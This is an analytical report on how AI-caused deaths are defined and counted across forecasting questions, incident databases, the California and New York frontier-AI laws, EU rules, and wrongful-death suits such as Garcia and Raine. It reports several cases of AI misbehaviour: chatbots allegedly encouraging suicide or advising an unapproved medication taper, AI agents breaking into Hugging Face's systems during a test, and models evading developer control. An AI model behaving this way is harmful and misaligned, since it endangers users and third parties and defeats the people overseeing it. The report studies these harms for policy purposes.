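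The forecasting site Metaculus asks forecasters about disasters caused by AI malfunctions. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets its threshold at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, and a companion question sets it at 100 deaths or $1 billion. According to one published summary of the rules, an AI system must behave unexpectedly, and disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI, do not count. In December 2024, the forecast for the larger disaster was 25%, based on 36 forecasters. In October 2025, Metaculus showed 40% for the larger disaster and 80% for the smaller one.

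Either deaths or financial damage can meet the threshold in these forecasts. A thousand deaths are equivalent to $1 billion in Carlini's question and to $200 billion in the larger Metaculus one. A software failure that shut down factories for a week and hurt nobody could therefore meet Carlini's threshold much more easily than the Metaculus one.

People tend to leave out the conditions attached to the 25% figure when they quote it. In October 2024, a forecaster at Samotsvety (2024), a group that was estimating the chances of events that might precede a threat to human existence, cited it simply as the chance of "1k deaths or $200b damage by 2032".

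Several other questions on Manifold differ mainly in which deaths they allow people to add together.

- Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* takes its definition of loss of life from the MIT initiative. It requires one incident or a clearly linked chain, with AI as a primary cause and human error not solely to blame. In December 2025, however, its author accepted that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could accumulate to 1,000, even if the fleet was safer than human drivers. The forecast was 73% in February 2026, from six traders.
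- Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* or 100 deaths allows only a single event and excludes ordinary software bugs. Its author nevertheless accepts the case of a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, which would presumably happen on many different days. In July 2025 traders gave it a 71% chance by the end of 2030.
- Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* allows deaths to accumulate over months if the same AI problem caused them all.
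- Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1* million deaths excludes any disaster whose risks the operators knew about and ignored.

One trader bought shares in the 1,000-death question because he expected AI weapons to kill that many people, but he would also win if deaths caused by one company's robotaxis slowly reached that total. So although the 73% and the 71% are close, they may not reflect similar opinions about similar dangers.

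### Five events under seven rules

The table shows how these rules apply to five cases from earlier sections: the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, Air France 447, the supervised car whose driver was reading a message, the driverless car that misclassified a pedestrian, and a suicide that a family blames on a chatbot. For the forecasting questions, each entry shows whether the deaths would count towards the threshold if they happened before the deadline.

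| Rule | 737 MAX | Air France 447 | Supervised car | Driverless car at fault | Suicide after chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if MCAS is AI | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an allegation |
| OECD | Unclear whether MCAS is AI | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot led to it even indirectly |
| CSET | Yes, if the user's definition of AI covers it | Depends on the same definition | Yes | Yes | Only if the person would otherwise have lived |
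| Carlini | Probably not | No | Probably not | Yes | Silent |
| Metaculus, malfunction | Unclear | Probably not | No, if the driver was negligent | Unclear whether separate crashes add up | Silent |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | Silent on what counts as AI | Probably not | Only if AI was a primary cause | Yes | Only if an investigation ties the death to the system |
| Manifold, single event | No | No | No | No | Only as one of 100 or more |

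The answers in the two aircraft columns depend mostly on how "AI" is defined. MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written. Hoffmann and Frase mention the 737 MAX crashes as harm involving an "algorithmic system", but they leave each user of their framework to define AI. The OECD's definition requires a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and it is debatable whether MCAS did that. Air France 447 is harder to classify because the autopilot had already disconnected. The crash would not have happened if the autopilot had stayed connected, but Airbus had designed it to disconnect when the speed readings disagreed.

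The rules differ most on the supervised car. All three databases include the death because the woman would have survived if the car had detected her. Carlini doesn't discuss supervising drivers, but the driver is in much the same position as the engineer who signs off on the bridge. The Metaculus rule would exclude the death because the driver failed to monitor the car. Most reliance deaths involve some lapse by a supervisor, so a forecast that excludes deaths involving such lapses covers few of them.

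Lion Air 610 killed 189 people, Air France 447 killed 228, and each of the other events killed one. On the broadest reading of the AI Incident Database's rule, AI was implicated in all 420 deaths. Under Carlini's rule the total is probably one, and under Manifold's single-event rule it is zero.

### A safer fleet that kills a thousand people

Under rules that add together deaths from separate crashes, a technology can count as a disaster even if it saves lives overall. Suppose driverless cars did a tenth of all American driving and killed a fifth as many people per mile as human drivers do. At recent rates, human drivers would kill about 3,900 people a year over that distance, and the driverless cars would kill 780. If the cars were at fault each time, they would reach 1,000 deaths in about 15 months. Manifold's question would then resolve as though a disaster had occurred, although the cars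 would have prevented about 4,000 deaths over that period.

Carlini's three-day limit doesn't remove the problem. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or nearly 10,000 every three days. If driverless cars took over all driving and cut deaths by four fifths, they would still kill about 2,000 people every three days.

This matters little for questions that close soon, because no fleet will be that large by 2027, but it matters more for questions that run to 2035. Metaculus is less affected because it asks about "an event" and requires a malfunction, though a forecaster who read "an event" loosely could still add up the crashes.

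One remedy is to count net deaths, by subtracting the number that human drivers would have caused. The hypothetical fleet's count would then be about −4,000 instead of 1,000. That is the right figure for deciding whether to allow the cars, but calculating it requires a comparison like Waymo's, with the same assumptions about mileage and human drivers. A net count also lets lives saved by one AI system offset deaths caused by another. If an AI system killed 1,000 people in one afternoon by seizing control of a chemical plant, the year's total could still be negative because of the cars. For chatbots there may be no baseline, because nobody knows how many people a chatbot has talked out of suicide.

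Counting only single events excludes car crashes that add up over time, but it can also exclude deaths that a shared fault causes in separate events. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 189 and 157 people, so neither would meet a threshold of 200 deaths in a single event, although MCAS contributed to all 346 deaths. Manifold's rule about the same AI problem handles this better, because it would combine the two crashes but not a thousand collisions that each had a different explanation. "The software didn't recognise a pedestrian" could describe one fault or hundreds, though, so somebody would still have to decide what makes two problems the same.

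The third remedy is to report each pathway separately. In this invented example, the total hides everything of interest.

| Pathway | Deaths in year 1 | Deaths in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance death | 80 | 40 |
| Direct AI action, not goal-directed | 10 | 25 |
| Goal-directed harm | 0 | 5 |
| Influence death | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Deaths from direct AI action might have risen only because people switched from supervised cars to driverless ones, which a reader could check by comparing the miles driven in each. The five goal-directed deaths would warrant an urgent investigation, even though that is the smallest number in the column.

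Reporting each pathway separately takes more work, because somebody has to classify every death and some are hard to classify. Lion Air 610 falls between a reliance death and direct AI action, and Tuovinen could not determine whether Autopilot was on in many of the Tesla crashes. A workable system would need a row for undetermined cases and a way to reclassify a death when an investigation ends. Even so, this seems the best of the three remedies, because a reader can still add up the rows, subtract a baseline from one of them or look only at large events, but can't recover the pathways from a single total. The OECD could collect most of what it needs by making the autonomy field mandatory and separating overreliance from misuse.

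### Using a count for the wrong purpose

A broad but-for rule is best for learning from accidents, because engineers want to know about every case in which better software might have protected someone, even if a human was also careless or nobody died. But that breadth makes the count a poor guide to liability. An entry for a lawsuit over a chatbot records a family's allegation, so citing the entry as evidence of fault would be circular.

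Carlini's at-fault rule is closer to what a court or an insurer needs, though courts can divide fault and his rule has to assign each death to one side. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to the company, but counting only the "primary cause" would leave the death out of the AI total. The rule would mislead a safety engineer more. In Tempe, the only person convicted was the operator. If Herzberg's death were not counted as caused by AI because of that conviction, the statistics would not show that the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

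Rules that count a death only if the AI behaved unexpectedly are meant to warn of a loss of control, so it makes sense for them to leave out ordinary car crashes and murders committed using AI. They don't work as a measure of total harm, because they omit most of the deaths described so far. They may also miss some of the cases they are meant to detect. People inside Boeing and Uber had seen signs of trouble before the 737 MAX and Tempe crashes, and the same could happen with a more capable system. If a company's AI escaped its control and killed people after staff had predicted that it might, the "rogue AI" question would exclude those deaths because the operators knew the risk and ignored it.

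## How do laws on general AI treat the person between the system and the death?

Lawmakers also have to decide which deaths a law covers, and their wording determines what an AI company must plan for, report or pay for. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful general-purpose models deal mainly with disasters involving dozens of victims. EU law can require a report after a single death, even if the AI system caused it indirectly. Courts use the law on negligence and defective products, not these reporting rules, to decide who compensates a bereaved family.

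### California's three kinds of conduct

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

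- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

Summaries tend to omit some of these conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank explainer, gives the threshold as "50 or more" people and lists the three kinds of conduct as though each were a catastrophic risk on its own. The Act requires both more than 50 casualties and one of the three kinds of conduct. The California State Assembly analysed an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100.

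The Act doesn't define "materially contribute", but the phrase suggests a looser link than "cause". The model need not be the main or final cause of the deaths. In the weapons category, a human still has to build and release the weapon, but the deaths fall within the definition despite that person's crime. The Act excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion resembles a but-for test, because a model that gives a terrorist a recipe he could have copied from a library probably makes little difference.

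The second category, by contrast, requires that no human was meaningfully involved. It is also narrower than it looks, because murder in California requires malice, meaning an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for life. Suppose an unsupervised model controls a hospital's drug dispensers, confuses two units of measurement and kills 60 patients. A pharmacist who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on the list, but not of murder. It is unclear how a court would look for malice in a model. On the most natural reading, the category doesn't cover all direct AI action, only goal-directed harm, in which a system kills as a means to a goal or predicts deaths and proceeds anyway.

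### When one death is enough

SB 53 separately lists "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so an injury to one person is enough to require a report. But the Act does not define loss of control, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition in the literature. Whether a developer must report an influence death could depend on the definition used.

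| Source | What counts as loss of control | A chatbot encourages suicide against its developer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Arguably counts |
| International AI Safety Report | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Does not count |
| Bill by US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Includes acting against instructions or breaking operators' rules | Probably counts |

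Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of lost control instead. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Their lowest degree, "deviation", covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion. If a life is worth about $13 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use, an event could kill about 100 people and still be a deviation. The threshold comes from national emergency planning and may suit that purpose, but it would be a poor rule for incident reports, because the first sign that a developer is losing control of a model may involve one death or none.

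### New York drops its intervening-human clause

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act under which harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

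The second condition would have excluded some serious risks. Suppose a model has 500 million users, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to build a weapon that kills hundreds of people. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 39%. Few people would consider that risk acceptable, but a developer could argue that an attack was not a probable consequence of releasing the model, because the chance of one that year was below 50%.

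A 2026 amendment replaced the whole text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its definition now matches California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended, and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
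| Human who inflicts the harm | Breaks the link unless three conditions hold | No special rule |
| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not a separate category | A separate category |

The new text covers more cases involving human wrongdoers but fewer in which a machine acts alone. Reckless behavior by an unsupervised model could have met the old definition, but the new one may require something equivalent to murder.

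The definition also has less serious consequences than before. The first version banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended Act mainly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer has less reason to dispute causation when the law requires a plan or report than when it bans deployment.

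New York's amended RAISE Act still lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The Act does not itself give victims a right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other law intact. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### "Directly or indirectly" in the EU

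The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a person's death. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report a death within ten days of learning about the incident. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, which is met if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident. In one example of an indirect link, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment. In another, a system classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to detect. If the patient dies in either case, it is a reliance death, and the doctor's decision does not break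 the link.

The draft then excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", so what companies must report depends largely on which errors count as unexpected. A doctor who stops checking a system that is nearly always right makes an error, but research on automation complacency gives reason to expect it. If companies could treat every such lapse as unexpected, they would have to report few deaths caused by reliance on AI.

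The medical examples are also of limited use, because the same guidance restricts reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights when the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one. Companies report deaths under the rules on medical devices instead. The AI Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. Its broad causal wording therefore applies to few of the systems that people rely on for their physical safety.

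Many of these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Separate EU rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied since August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. Under the code, a company must report a death within ten days, and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15, if it establishes or reasonably suspects that its model caused it. A company that reasonably suspected its chatbot had led to a user's suicide would therefore have to report the death, although California and New York might not require it to.

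### Who has to prove what

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Lawyers disagreed over whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems, except free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for deaths and injuries that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces.

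A bereaved family must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several situations:

- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
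- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. These rules would help the family of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car, because the family could not be expected to explain how the car's software misclassified her.

The directive also keeps an older rule, important for reliance deaths, that a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Florida jury made Tesla liable for 33% of the compensation. If a European court found a car defective in a similar case, it could make the manufacturer pay all the compensation and then try to recover a share from the driver.

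The victim's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the award, and a manufacturer could argue that suicide counts as fault. The presumptions may also help less with influence deaths, because the software and conversation records that a company can disclose do not show what the person would have done without the conversation.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

American families have brought the best-known lawsuits over influence deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, alleging wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

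In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also accepted that the app could be a product where the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Several other families with similar claims also agreed to settle.

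*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and encouraged him to act on them. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's answer that, to the extent that there was any cause, the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case still appears to be pending, with no public verdict or settlement by November 2026.

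OpenAI's answer combines two defences. One is that ChatGPT was not a but-for cause, because Adam might have died anyway. His use of ChatGPT proves very little about whether it caused his death. What the chatbot told a particular person is much better evidence than the fact that they used it, because so many people use it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and about 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If its users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Raising or lowering their risk by 1% would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year.

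The other defence is that a suicide is an intervening act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that suicide normally breaks the causal chain if the defendant was merely negligent, unless the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can also be liable. In 1988 the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a church whose pastors had counselled a suicidal young man, because the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it owes its chatbot's users no greater duty than a pastor owes the people he counsels.

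The comparison with the pastors is weak in one respect, because they were not selling a product designed to keep people talking. Courts also make an exception when the defendant had a duty to guard against suicide, as when a hospital fails to watch a patient it knows is suicidal. The families have to persuade a court that a company whose chatbot recognises suicidal messages has a similar duty. The argument that the person chose freely is also weaker when the user was 14 or 16.

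A history of suicidal thoughts supports the defence that the person would have died without the chatbot, but weakens the defence based on the person's own choice, because it makes the death easier to foresee and the choice less free. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, allege that he had no such history. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT led him from Stoicism towards nihilism over three months. This account helps them argue that he would otherwise have lived. But OpenAI can say that it had little reason to foresee his death until he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, 23 days before he died.

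IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the claims in this suit and two related ones include deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. California makes that a crime, so its law can hold one person responsible for contributing to another's choice to die. But proving that OpenAI acted deliberately would be much harder than proving it was careless.

### Deaths that the user did not choose

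Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping that no doctor had approved. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She was not trying to die, and if the advice misled her, her decision to follow it was not informed. The intervening-act defence is therefore weaker here than in *Raine*.

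Her parents must instead prove that she would not have stopped her medication without ChatGPT, and that stopping it killed her. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the case has joined coordinated claims over GPT-4o, the model she used. OpenAI has withdrawn that model from the consumer app, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

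In other suits, the user allegedly killed somebody else. Hindustan Times lists claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University and over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. The victims in these cases made no choice, but OpenAI can argue that the user's decision to kill was an intervening act. The families' best answer is that a deliberate crime doesn't excuse a company that could foresee it and had a duty to guard against it, but they would first have to establish that duty.

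### Why lawmakers single out goal-directed harm

Lawmakers in California and New York had few or no deaths from goal-directed harm to cite. The findings in California's SB 53 concern what advanced systems "could have" the capability to do. The California Legislature quoted a statement that refers to a working group, which described growing evidence of risk from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

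A lack of deaths so far is weak evidence that future models will be safe. Waymo can test its cars over millions of miles before it expands, but a new general-purpose model may do things no earlier model could. Compensation also works badly for the largest disasters. If a model killed 10,000 people and each family was owed $5 million, the total would be $50 billion, a hundred times the annual revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large. A company that couldn't pay that much would have too little financial reason to prevent the disaster, and the victims' families wouldn't be paid in full.

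AI agents have already attacked real systems without permission, though no death has been publicly linked to these incidents. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July had taken part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents make a ban on waiting for the first deaths more reasonable, but they don't show how likely such agents are to kill.

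### What the thresholds leave out

Critics object that laws written around mass casualties and machines acting alone fail to cover the deaths that are already happening. The table tests this objection with five invented cases. It assumes that the model is large enough for the American laws to apply and that the EU's reporting rules cover it.

| Case | Catastrophic risk in California and New York? | Must the developer report it there? | Must the company report it in the EU? |
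|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone kills 60 people to reach a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model acting alone kills one person to reach a goal | No | Only if this is loss of control | Yes |
| A model acting alone makes a dosing error that kills 60 | Probably not | Only if this is loss of control | Yes, perhaps under medical device rules |
| A doctor follows a model's wrong advice and one patient dies | No | Probably not | Yes, perhaps under medical device rules |
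| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it | No | Only under a broad definition of loss of control | Yes, if the company reasonably suspects a link |

The objection is correct but doesn't go far enough. As the third row shows, the American definitions also miss accidents in which a machine acts alone. Lowering the threshold to one death would not bring these accidents within the definitions, and the doctor's patient and the chatbot's user would still fall outside the three kinds of conduct.

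Defenders of these laws reply that other laws cover the remaining deaths. Families can sue for negligence or defective design, and the amended RAISE Act expressly preserves those claims. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. A third California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. California therefore addresses influence deaths through laws other than SB 53.

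This reply is more convincing about compensation than about prevention. A lawsuit begins after someone has died, may take years and often ends in a private settlement, as *Garcia* did. A regulator that depends on lawsuits learns only about the deaths that families discover and can afford to pursue. California could keep its high threshold for safety plans and still require developers to report any death they reasonably suspect their model contributed to, as the EU's code does. Even then, chatbot companies would miss many cases, because they usually can't tell whether a user who stops writing has died or stopped using the service.
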